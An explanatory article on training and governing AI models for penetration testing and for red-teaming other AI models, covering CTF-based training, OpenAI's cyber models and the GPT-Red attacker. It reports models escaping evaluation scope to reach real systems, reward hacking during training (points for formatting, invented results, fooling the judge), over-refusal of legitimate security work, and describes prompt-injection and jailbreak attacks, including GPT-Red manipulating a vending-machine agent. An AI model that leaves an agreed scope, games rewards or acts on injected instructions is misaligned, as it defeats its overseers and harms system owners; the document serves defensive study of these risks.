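# Governing the training of AI systems for offensive security and adversarial roles

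## What these models are for and what training can change

Offensive security means attacking computer systems, with the owner's permission, to find and fix their weaknesses. Specialists have long done this work by hand, helped by software tools. AI developers now train language models to do it, and they train other models to attack AI systems. Such training is hard to govern, partly because criminals want the same skill, and partly because training a model for this job can change how it behaves in all its other jobs.

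### An authorised test

The standard exercise is the penetration test, an attempt to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". The quotation is from *CHECK penetration testing*, by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber security.

Suppose a water company hires a firm to run such a test. Under the NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), which binds approved firms that test British public bodies and critical infrastructure, the two sides first hold a scoping meeting to agree which systems the testers will attack, which threats they will imitate and what types of test they will run. The company might include its customer website and office network. It might exclude the pump controllers, because a crash could cut off the water, and the payment processor, because it belongs to someone else. The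 testers then have to look for a gentler way to check the pump controllers, such as comparing software version numbers with lists of known flaws.

In the attack that follows, they find that the website runs an outdated component, use a flaw in it to run one harmless command on the server, and try to move from there into the office network. They tell the client which tests are under way. They are not allowed to damage anything on purpose, they take no sensitive data beyond what the report needs, and they clean up what they leave behind. The report lists the machines in and out of scope, the flaws, and the recommended repairs.

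Without the agreed list, the same work is a break-in. *Pre-engagement Interactions*, part of the testers' own Penetration Testing Execution Standard, lists legal trouble among the possible results of skimping on preparation.

Red teaming is broader. NIST's *red team*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines a red team as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attack on an organisation, to show what a successful attack would do and which defences work. Radack (2008), in *Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, describes covert tests that senior management approves without the IT staff knowing. These give a better picture of everyday security than announced tests, but they cost more, carry more risk and don't find every flaw. Attack simulation means acting as a chosen type of intruder, such as an employee who has a password and wants an administrator's.

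Some models do offensive security work on computer systems. They read code, probe networks and write exploits, which are code or sequences of steps that turn a flaw into access. GPT-6 Cyber is a recent example. Attacker models, such as GPT-Red, target other AI models. They write text, such as a cleverly worded prompt or a web page with a hidden instruction, that makes another model leak a secret or do something its developers forbade. The developers then use those failures to test and retrain the model that failed.

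### Skill, refusals and dispositions

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code, and it picks up a great deal about how software works and fails. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate the answers developers want from examples paired with requests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Hacking is well suited to reinforcement learning. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that an exploit either triggers the flaw or it doesn't, so the scoring needs no human judge.

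Any of these stages can change a model's skill, such as its ability to find a flaw in a program and write a working exploit. Training can also move the refusal boundary, the line between the requests a model carries out and those it declines. And it can change the model's general dispositions, its habits across all its work, such as whether it reports honestly, still refuses to help with harm unrelated to hacking, and stops at a limit someone has set.

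Training can change a model's skill at security work, which requests it refuses, or both, but people use the term "cyber model" without saying which has changed. Two OpenAI models from the spring of 2026 show the difference. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes GPT-5.4-Cyber as a fine-tuned version of GPT-5.4 that accepts more security work and can also do more of it, including analyzing compiled software without its source code. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published three weeks later, explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat the ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test. A test of skill alone might therefore find little difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, even though the Cyber version accepts some requests that the ordinary one refuses.

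Others can also change a model's limits without the developer's consent. Zhuo and colleagues cite research showing that fine-tuning on a small dataset can break a model's safety training. Anyone with a copy of the model can do this cheaply, and the model keeps its skills.

Dispositions are harder to see, because a single request seldom reveals them. The water company would not rehire testers who had wandered into the payment processor, however good their report. Models have done something similar. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that over the summer of 2026 models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Moving the refusal boundary would not have helped, since a model is right to accept an authorised test. The relevant disposition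 is staying inside the test once it has started. A leaky test environment can let a well-behaved model out too, so these incidents don't prove a bad disposition on their own. The worry specific to training is that it may shift dispositions as a by-product, as happens in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples produces a broadly harmful model.

### The same exploit, right and wrong

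The outdated component on the water company's website could be React Server Components, a tool for building web pages, and the flaw could be CVE-2025-55182, which lets an outsider run commands on the server. OpenAI used this flaw to show how its access levels differ. When asked to write and document a working exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered a version scanner and some detection rules instead. The same model, set up for defenders whose identity OpenAI had checked, wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on.

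A second request was to run the exploit against a live website and execute "uname", a command that only prints details of the operating system. This time the checked defender's version also declined. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and, in a trial on a test service, retrieved the system details.

Running that command against the water company's website produces a finding for the report, but running it against the payment processor is an intrusion and, in most countries, a crime. The code is identical in both cases, and the request can be too, apart from the web address. The address doesn't show whether its owner has agreed to the test, because that permission is in a contract the model has not been given.

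Could the user just mention the contract? Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, looked at what happens when people do. They took 2,390 prompts from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers, so that every prompt was legitimate. Three models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B) refused 12.2% of them overall. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload" in them, against 11.2% of the rest. Prompts that stated the user's authorisation fared worse than prompts that didn't:

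| Prompts | Refused without a statement of authorisation | Refused with one |
|---|---|---|
| All | 11.6% | 21.8% |
| Those with attack vocabulary | 28.7% | 50.0% |

The students' statements that they were authorised caused some of the refusals. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the prompts to remove those statements, refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. The pattern is therefore not fully explained by students mentioning their authorisation mainly when they asked for something sensitive. Campbell and colleagues guess that the models had learned to associate such claims with people trying to trick them.

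The figures describe old models, so they don't show current refusal rates, but the underlying problem remains. Anyone can falsely claim to have permission, so a model that always accepted the claim would have no refusal boundary left, while one that gives it no weight turns away the people it is meant to help. This was also a commercial problem. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that some of OpenAI's security partners had complained of refusals from earlier GPT models before the company released GPT-5.4-Cyber.

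OpenAI handles this by vetting users in advance and then loosening the model's restrictions for their accounts. Vetting users doesn't establish who owns the server they are targeting, and a vetted tester can still mistype an address or go beyond the contract. OpenAI acknowledges this gap and says that wider access will require more confidence about which systems users are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

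### Whether to build them at all

Zhuo and colleagues make the fullest case for training models to attack, and their argument is mainly economic. A tailored attack used to take an expert weeks or months. Attackers therefore spent that effort on a few rich targets and used generic tools against everyone else, so small organisations were safe from tailored attacks.

An AI agent (a model that acts through tools, over many steps) changes the sum. An attack pays, on average, whenever

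p × g > c

where p is the chance of success, g the gain from a success and c the cost of an attempt. Take some invented figures. If an expert's labour costs $20,000 and the victim is good for $5,000, the attack loses money even when it is certain to work. If an agent makes the attempt for $2, it pays at one success in 2,500. So agents need not be brilliant to be dangerous, only cheap and numerous.

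When Zhuo and colleagues made this argument in February 2026, they conceded that agents might not routinely discover unknown flaws. That caveat is hardly necessary now. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had beaten the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) that the UK's AI Security Institute had built.

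The next step in the argument is that developers can't keep hacking skills from attackers. Filtering hacking material out of the training data leaves the model able to reason about code, and an agent can look up the rest. Clever prompts and fine-tuning can defeat safety training. Output filters don't help once an attacker runs a copy of the model on private hardware, and access restrictions fail when a model leaks or someone else builds one as capable. If attackers will have such agents anyway, defenders should have them first. The defenders' agents need to carry out attacks, because a list of possible flaws doesn't show which ones an attacker could actually use.

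As conditions, Zhuo and colleagues want developers to measure the skill of each version of an offensive model, base its release on the result, and confine the models to isolated practice networks that log every action. Developers should then put what the models discover there into separate defensive models, which find and repair flaws but cannot attack. Only the defensive models should circulate freely.

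If gated models leak, as the paper says, the offensive model may also leak from its practice network, in which case its builders will have created the threat they feared. The paper doesn't resolve this tension. Its section on opposing views deals mostly with whether attackers will adopt AI and whether progress might stall. To keep the model's offensive skill among responsible researchers, the paper suggests access controls, but it concedes that the problem is hard.

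The strongest objection is that the skill will spread and attackers will get more out of it than defenders. Dave Chismon of the NCSC gave the best reason for thinking so in *One does not simply defend agentically*, a September 2026 blog post, although he was writing about defence in general and not about whether to train such models. According to Martin's account of the post, Chismon argued that an attacker's software gets immediate feedback on whether it has succeeded, while defence often has no clear state of success. Defence also takes place on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a human has to weigh each step and answer for it. The immediate feedback that makes hacking well suited to reinforcement learning also makes these models more useful to attackers. The skill is already spreading. In late 2026 the NCSC issued *Familiar weaknesses, exploited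 faster*, its advice on protecting organisations from attacks created with "agentic offensive frameworks".

One reply is that Chismon's point covers only part of a defender's work. Patching a live network is slow and risky. But a defender can also look for flaws in a program before it ships, or attack a copy of their own network. Both give the same clean signal an attacker gets, and an attempt that goes wrong does no harm.

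Some evidence suggests that these models can help defenders. Project Glasswing gave a small group of large US technology firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares those firms with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as fast as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number did not change. The extra disclosures therefore gave attackers no visible help, but attacks did not fall either.

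Mosk's result is encouraging, but it shows what defenders achieved with a head start. The attackers had no official access to the model, and the defenders were among the best-equipped companies in the world. The result supports building such a model and restricting access to it. It is much weaker evidence for what happens once both sides have one, or for organisations, like the water company, that can't repair flaws as fast as a technology giant can.

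Metasploit and other tools that automated parts of hacking offer a partial precedent for the longer run. They caused alarm in the 2000s, according to a commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank. Attackers used them, but serious defenders adopted them too, and they became ordinary equipment. In the commentary's account, the danger lies in the transition, before defenders adapt. An agent that works unsupervised could make that period much harder than Metasploit did. Martin reports that, by September 2026, software makers were issuing patches at record rates and nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

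None of this settles whether attackers or defenders gain more. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) treats that question as less useful than how to shift the balance towards defence, wherever it now lies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also leaves the question open, and says the answer depends partly on choices about research funding, deployment standards and who gets access to which models. If that is right, whether anyone should train a model to hack depends on who will hold the model and whether it stays within the limits they set.

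## Training models to attack computer systems

Most published methods for training a hacking agent date from 2025 and start from capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs). In a CTF, someone hides a string of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable program, file or website. Competitors solve the challenge by producing the flag, so a script can check their answers. Students and professionals have competed in CTFs for years, and many publish write-ups of their solutions, which gives trainers a large stock of exercises and answers.

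### Learning from successful attempts

A write-up gives the route that worked but leaves out most of what an agent needs to learn, which is how to run a command, read an unhelpful error message and try something else. To get records of that process, trainers use a method called rejection sampling. They have an existing model attempt a challenge many times, keep only the attempts that end with the right flag, and fine-tune a second model to imitate them.

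Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, trained language model agents on security challenges that actually ran. They took 658 challenges from a teaching archive at Arizona State University. Each old challenge needs its own server, software libraries and settings, and rebuilding one can take an expert an hour. The team instead had a language model write the set-up files, at about half a second per challenge. In three rounds of automatic checks, 650 of the 658 challenges worked every time. Each challenge ran in a container, a sealed-off environment in which an attack can't reach anything else.

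DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, two models with freely downloadable weights, then attempted the challenges, with up to 40 turns per attempt. Many attempts stalled, so the team added two aids. Where they could match a challenge to a public write-up, they put the write-up in the prompt with the flag removed. In a trial across six models, this raised the average number of solved challenges from 168 to 217. They later cut the write-up from the record, so the model trained on these records learned from attempts that looked unaided. They also varied details such as file locations and port numbers between attempts. With four attempts per challenge, Qwen3-Coder solved 211 challenges with these variations and 169 without them.

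All this produced 1,006 successful attempts at 274 challenges. Zhuo's team kept at most two per challenge so that easy challenges would not dominate, leaving 486 examples.

*Cyber-Zero*, an earlier project by Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), generated training examples without running any challenges. The team collected 6,188 write-ups and had DeepSeek-V3 simulate both the player and the computer. As the player, the model saw only the challenge description and typed commands. As the computer, it had the write-up and the flag, and made up the output a real machine would plausibly have printed. When the player got stuck, the simulated computer could add a short hint. The team kept the 9,464 attempts that reached the right flag, followed the required format and agreed with the write-up, as judged by another model.

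Both projects fine-tuned the same three Qwen3 models, which have 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Both tested the models on 323 challenges from three collections, at high-school, university and professional level. The figures are the average share of challenges solved in a single attempt.

| Model | Before training | After CTF-Dojo (486 examples) | After Cyber-Zero (9,464 examples) |
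|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

CTF-Dojo's scores are now out of date. Most of the solved challenges came from the high-school collection, where its largest model reached 83.5%, compared with 10.4% at university level. Its finding that the method needs little data has lasted. Cyber-Zero used almost twenty times as many examples and gained only 1.5 points more on the largest model. Real feedback from a running system may explain this, since a simulated computer can print output that no real one would. But the two training sets also differ in their challenges and hints, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

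The largest CTF-Dojo model slightly outscored both of its teachers (DeepSeek-V3 averaged 30.3% and Qwen3-Coder 24.5%). It had imitated only their successes, which helps explain the result. A developer can therefore use weaker hacking models to train a somewhat stronger one. The CTF-Dojo paper acknowledges in its ethics statement that the method lowers the technical barrier to training such agents, for attackers as well as defenders. The paper nevertheless includes a plan to release the code and data pipeline under an open-source licence.

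### Rewarding a captured flag

Unlike imitation, which depends on someone else's successes, reinforcement learning needs only challenges and a way to score the model's own attempts. In *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025) built Random-Crypto, a generator that can produce unlimited challenges. It picks one of 50 kinds of weak encryption, draws a random key and a random flag, encrypts the flag, and has a language model write a short story around the result. Because the generator creates the flag, the correct answer is always available for scoring.

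The team used 5,000 generated challenges to train Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta that could write and run Python code. An attempt earned points for four things:

| What the model did | Points |
|---|---|
| Gave the correct flag | 1.0 |
| Ran code without an error | 0.5 |
| Wrote a valid request to run code | 0.2 |
| Put its answer in the right format | 0.1 |

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), judges each attempt against other attempts at the same challenge. Here the model made eight attempts at a time. In the standard form of the method, attempt *i* gets the weight

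A_i = (r_i − m) / s

where r_i is its score, m the average score of the eight, and s their standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with a positive weight more likely and those with a negative weight less likely. Suppose one attempt finds the flag and earns all 1.8 points, while the other seven run working code, present a wrong flag neatly and earn 0.8. The average is 0.925, so the successful attempt gets a weight of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4. The model shifts strongly towards whatever the successful attempt did differently.

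Suppose the challenge is too hard and all eight attempts fail. If they all earn 0.8, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. If some earn 0.8 and others crash and earn 0.3, the model learns to write code that runs, whether or not it solves the challenge. Muzsai and his co-authors had this problem in early trials, when the model collected the points for tidy formatting and stopped pursuing the flag, so they trained only on easy challenges. They also had to deduct points for made-up results, because the model would write a program and then invent an answer before the program had run.

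After 250 training steps on a single graphics processor, the version trained without hints solved 88% of the easy test challenges at least once in eight tries. The size of the improvement is less clear, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 10% in its tables and 35% in its introduction. The 10% matches the untrained model's score on the full test set, which includes harder challenges, so 35% is probably the fairer baseline. The trained model was also inconsistent, solving only 24% of the challenges in at least five of the eight tries.

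Little of the code-breaking skill carried over to other kinds of hacking. On picoCTF, a public set of 120 mixed challenges, the share solved at least once rose by between 1 and 11 percentage points, depending on whether the training had included hints. The gain was small partly because 95 of the challenges come with files that the agent could not handle well. Even so, a model trained in code-breaking is far from able to do a penetration tester's job.

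None of the three methods scores how a model behaves on its way to the flag. This hardly matters in a CTF, where the whole container is there to be attacked. It matters more on the water company's network, which includes a payment processor that the testers must leave alone. A model trained only on CTFs has practised capturing flags without ever having a reason to stop.

### OpenAI's cyber models

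OpenAI's specialised models start from far stronger general ones. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, counts four of them in 2026. They share a family name, but OpenAI did not make the same changes to each.

In April, GPT-5.4-Cyber brought both fewer refusals and more skill. The May preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly brought fewer refusals. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber in June and called the new version both "more permissive and more capable", according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). The new version scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a flaw it has been pointed to, while the ordinary GPT-5.5 scored 25.95%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. Because the May and June versions have the same name, claims about what GPT-5.5-Cyber can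 do are hard to interpret unless they give the month.

The next model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, came out in August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) described it as a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model at the time. OpenAI also trained it for exploit development and advanced security research, according to the company's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

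For this model OpenAI published a figure that comes close to measuring refusals alone. It put a set of advanced requests to several models, on subjects such as getting past a login or chaining several flaws together, and counted how often each one responded. The Hacker News (2026) reports the results:

| Model | Advanced security requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
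| GPT-5.6 Sol, with access for vetted defenders | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Penligent, a security vendor, warns against equating a model's response with a working attack. It also points out that in OpenAI's results, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol outperforms GPT-5.6-Cyber on some tasks. A model can therefore be far more willing to comply than its general counterpart and still perform worse on some tasks.

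OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which is built on GPT-6 Astra, in November. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company trained the model to find and validate exploitable flaws while staying within the scope that researchers set. Staying within scope had not previously been a headline purpose, and it concerns the model's dispositions more than its skill or refusals.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, up from 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. That 32.1% is lower than GPT-5.5-Cyber's 39.5% in June, although OpenAI reported in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed GPT-5.5-Cyber on this test. The test set-up must have changed in between, so only scores from the same round are comparable.

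### What specialisation adds

The announcements encourage readers to compare each cyber model with the last one. OpenAI had GPT-6 Cyber reproduce 1,724 known flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, and it built working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same supporting software, built exploits for 166. Sol is both an older model and a general one, so the difference reflects ordinary progress between generations as well as specialisation.

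GPT-6 Astra is the better comparison for GPT-6 Cyber, which is the same model with extra training. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, a modest gain over Astra's 42.4%. Astra scored ten points higher than the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Irregular, an outside security lab, found even less difference between the two. On its FrontierCyber suite, which uses real systems, GPT-6 Cyber solved 90 of 288 challenges and Astra solved 96. The gap could be chance, but it gives no sign that GPT-6 Cyber has an advantage. Riley reports that Irregular considered the two broadly comparable, except on long tasks with many steps, where GPT-6 Cyber did better. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges.

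The jump between generations of general models was much larger. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 FrontierCyber challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

Outside the tests, GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity. Mozilla has fixed many of them. OpenAI credits the specialised model in its announcement, but it is hard to say whether Astra would have found most of the same flaws, had its safeguards allowed the search, without a comparable run.

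Those safeguards are the biggest difference between the two models for a user, because a penetration tester gets no benefit from a model's skill if it refuses the task. The August completion rates were 1.5% for Sol and 95.0% for its cyber version, and OpenAI's vetted access for defensive work did almost nothing to close that gap. Astra's rate may differ from Sol's, but if it is similarly low, GPT-6 Cyber's main advantage for offensive work is that it refuses fewer requests.

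The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested what three general OpenAI models can do when they don't refuse to attack. For *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it switched off their cyber safeguards and had them attack Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no route planted by its designers for the attacker to find. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

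Conditions somewhat favoured the models, because nobody was defending the network and a set-up error gave them more initial access than AISI intended. The result still shows that a general model can carry out a long attack on a well-secured network without being trained specifically for it. This is consistent with OpenAI's own ratings, which place both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber at Critical, the top level of its scale for cyber risk, while GPT-5.6-Cyber was only at High.

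Anthropic has described the same thing in Claude Mythos Preview, which in April became the first model to complete an earlier and easier AISI range. In its announcement of the model, Anthropic wrote that it had not explicitly trained the model for these abilities, and that they came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is the developer's own account, and it omits how many security exercises the general training contained. It is still plausible, because much exploit writing starts with finding out why a program malfunctions, which is ordinary programming work.

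Even if a developer never trains a model specifically for cyber work, continuing to improve its general model will leave it with one that is good at attacking computer systems but refuses to do so. Governance decisions therefore shift toward who should get a version without the refusals and what habits to train into that version, because the developer has much less choice about whether the skill exists.

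### Leaving the material out

Developers can try to limit a model's hacking ability by removing cyberattack material from its training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot did this to limit misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

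Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, and the loss may be greater on harder tasks if this test is easy for a model this strong. But the filtered model still scored 48 points above its predecessor, while an unfiltered one would have scored 57.5 points above. The model therefore kept about five sixths of the improvement without the material that most directly teaches the skill. This is expected if most of the skill comes from general coding ability, and it supports the argument, made in the 2026 paper on teaching agents to hack, that filtering leaves this ability in place.

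Filtering training data is harder to bypass than refusals, because a clever prompt can overcome a refusal but can't elicit a skill the model never learned. This matters most for open-weight models such as Kimi, because developers can't enforce access checks or output filters on private copies. Moonshot made Kimi's weights public in November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). But filtering can't distinguish between users, so it also weakens the model for defenders who want to test their own networks.

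Public weights also let other people continue the training. CTF-Dojo added almost ten points to a 32-billion-parameter model with 486 examples, made from public challenges using two freely available models. That model was weak and had a lot of room to improve, so the same few hundred examples might not restore what Moonshot removed from a much stronger one. Anyone who wanted to try would need the hardware to train a far larger model, but the exercises and the method are already public.

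## Training models to attack other AI models

An attacker model trains against another language model, which the developer can retrain between attempts, whereas the software a hacking agent practises on stays the same. Attacks on a language model also usually lack proof of success, such as the flag a hacking agent captures, so training requires another way to judge whether an attack worked.

Suppose a water company uses an AI assistant to sort customers' emails, and the assistant's developer wants to know whether an email could trick it into revealing another customer's address. The attacker model receives that goal and writes an email. The target, here the assistant, reads the email and acts on it. A judge then scores the result. It can be a program that checks where the data went, or another language model that reads the target's reply. The score sets the attacker's reward for reinforcement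 learning, and the process repeats with a new email or goal.

A prompt injection is an instruction that diverts a model from what its user wants. It is indirect when it arrives in something the model reads, such as an email or web page, and direct when the attacker sends it straight to the model. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden.

### Rewarding variety

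An attacker rewarded only for success tends to find one trick and repeat it. The tester then learns about only one weakness, and retraining the target on many rewordings of the trick teaches it to resist only that attack. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues measured this problem at OpenAI in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. When they just prompted a model to write jailbreaks, the results were varied but only 1% worked. Training the model for success alone raised the success rate to 96% but cut stylistic variety from 0.67 to 0.05, on a scale where 0 means identical.

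Their remedy was to give the attacker thousands of different goals, and to let it make several attempts at each one. Every attempt after the first earned a diversity reward:

d = 1 − max sim(p_t, p_T)

where p_T is the new attack, p_t is any earlier attack on the same goal, and sim measures how alike two attacks are. The maximum picks out the earlier attack that most resembles the new one. To compare attacks, the team converted each into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then removed the part that reflected the goal, so that mostly style remained.

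The team multiplied each attack's success score by its diversity score, d. In an invented example, a near-copy of an earlier attack might score 0.9 for success but only 0.1 for diversity, which gives 0.09. A more original attack that scores 0.6 for success and 0.5 for diversity gets 0.30, so the attacker is rewarded for finding something new. The team also had to penalise long attacks, because the attacker could otherwise raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text.

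With the full method, 79% of attacks worked, down from 96%, and style variety recovered to 0.48. The drop matters little to a tester, since both attackers always succeeded at least once in ten attempts. But the 79% counts any reply that a general content filter flagged as harmful, and only 3% of the attacks drew out the particular thing the attacker was supposed to get. Training had rewarded both results, and the attacker mostly learned to produce the easier one. Beutel and colleagues warn of a related danger, that an attacker can earn its reward by fooling the judge without finding any weakness in the target.

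The attacker also started as a model without safety training, because a safety-trained model might refuse to write attacks. Such an attacker therefore refuses almost nothing, even before it learns to attack.

### The attacker-defender objective

GPT-4 Turbo stayed fixed throughout those experiments. If the target also learns, a repeated trick stops working and the attacker has to find another. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), 86.3% of the attacker's prompts used the same tactic when the target was fixed, but no tactic accounted for more than 29.8% when the target was also learning.

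Liu and colleagues treat the contest as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In slightly simplified notation, the objective is

min_A max_D E[ r(x, y) ]

A is the probability that the attacker writes each possible prompt x, and D is the probability that the defender gives each possible response y to that prompt. The judge's score r runs from −1 for an unsafe response to 1 for a safe and useful one, and E is the average over the prompts and responses that the two produce. The defender adjusts D to raise the average score, and the attacker adjusts A to lower it.

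From this, Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing policy alone, the defender answers every prompt safely. If some prompt still drew an unsafe response, the attacker could send it every time and hold the defender's average score at −1. But the defender could score 0 by refusing everything, so it would do better by changing its policy, and the players would not be at equilibrium.

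The proof doesn't show that training ever reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means only that the judge rates the response as safe. A model that refused every request would also satisfy the guarantee. Liu and colleagues therefore include harmless requests in training, which the attacker rewrites to look suspicious, and penalise the defender for refusing them. If the rewards for harm and for refusal each have size 1, the defender gets the scores below, and the attacker gets the same scores with the opposite sign.

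| Request | Defender's response | Harm score | Refusal score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Harmful | Refusal | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Harmless | Safe, helpful answer | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | +1 | −1 | 0 |

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue against a zero-sum game in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. They point out that an attacker rewarded for every failure of the defender can win by making it produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. In their method, AdvGame, the attacker earns its reward on a harmful request only if the defender complies, and on a harmless one only if the defender avoids answering. The defender does best on harmful requests by offering safe, related information, a response that earns nothing in the table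 above.

The gibberish objection is weaker against the scoring in the table. Gibberish would probably count as neither harmful nor a refusal, so the attacker would lose outright on a harmless request. But the defender would then get full marks for a useless answer, which is a different flaw.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI moved from the 2024 experiments to production in steps. In December 2025, *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to find weaknesses in the company's browser agent. GPT-Red followed in July 2026. OpenAI trained it with as much computing power as some of its largest post-training runs (all training after pretraining), according to *GPT-Red* (2026).

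GPT-Red learned by self-play, training against a varied set of defender models that were learning at the same time. Each scenario specified what GPT-Red could control, such as the body of an email, part of a file or a banner on a web page, and what counted as a successful attack. GPT-Red earned a reward for causing a valid failure, while the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task. The rewards aren't strictly zero-sum, because a defender that ignores the attack but fails its task loses reward without GPT-Red gaining any.

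By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI set it against, up to and including GPT-5.5. To test whether the skill carried over, OpenAI copied a published prompt-injection challenge whose scenarios and goals differed from those in training. In attacks on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%. OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts or how much time each side had, so part of the gap may come from persistence, which is still useful to a developer that wants many attacks at low cost.

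GPT-Red also attacked a working system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It tested its attacks on a simulated copy, where it could see the agent's actions, and then used them on the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer that for 50 cents also, and cancelled another customer's order.

A third test compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, which was only prompted to attack. In ten scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on, each model tried to make a coding agent leak sensitive data. GPT-Red succeeded in more of them and used less text. The sample is small, but the gain from specialised training looks clearer here than for GPT-6 Cyber, which Irregular found performed about as well as the general model it was built on.

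OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had helped train each production model since GPT-5.3. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the best production model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of attack that worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol.

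GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000. Attackers can try many times, however, and if each attempt had an independent chance of success at that rate, about 1,400 attempts would give even odds of at least one success. GPT-5.6 had also trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the figure partly measures how well it learned to resist this particular attacker. The test used new scenarios but the same attacker, and a different one might do better. gmagazine's *OpenAI Details GPT-Red* reports that OpenAI still relies on people for attacks that use images or unfold over several turns of conversation.

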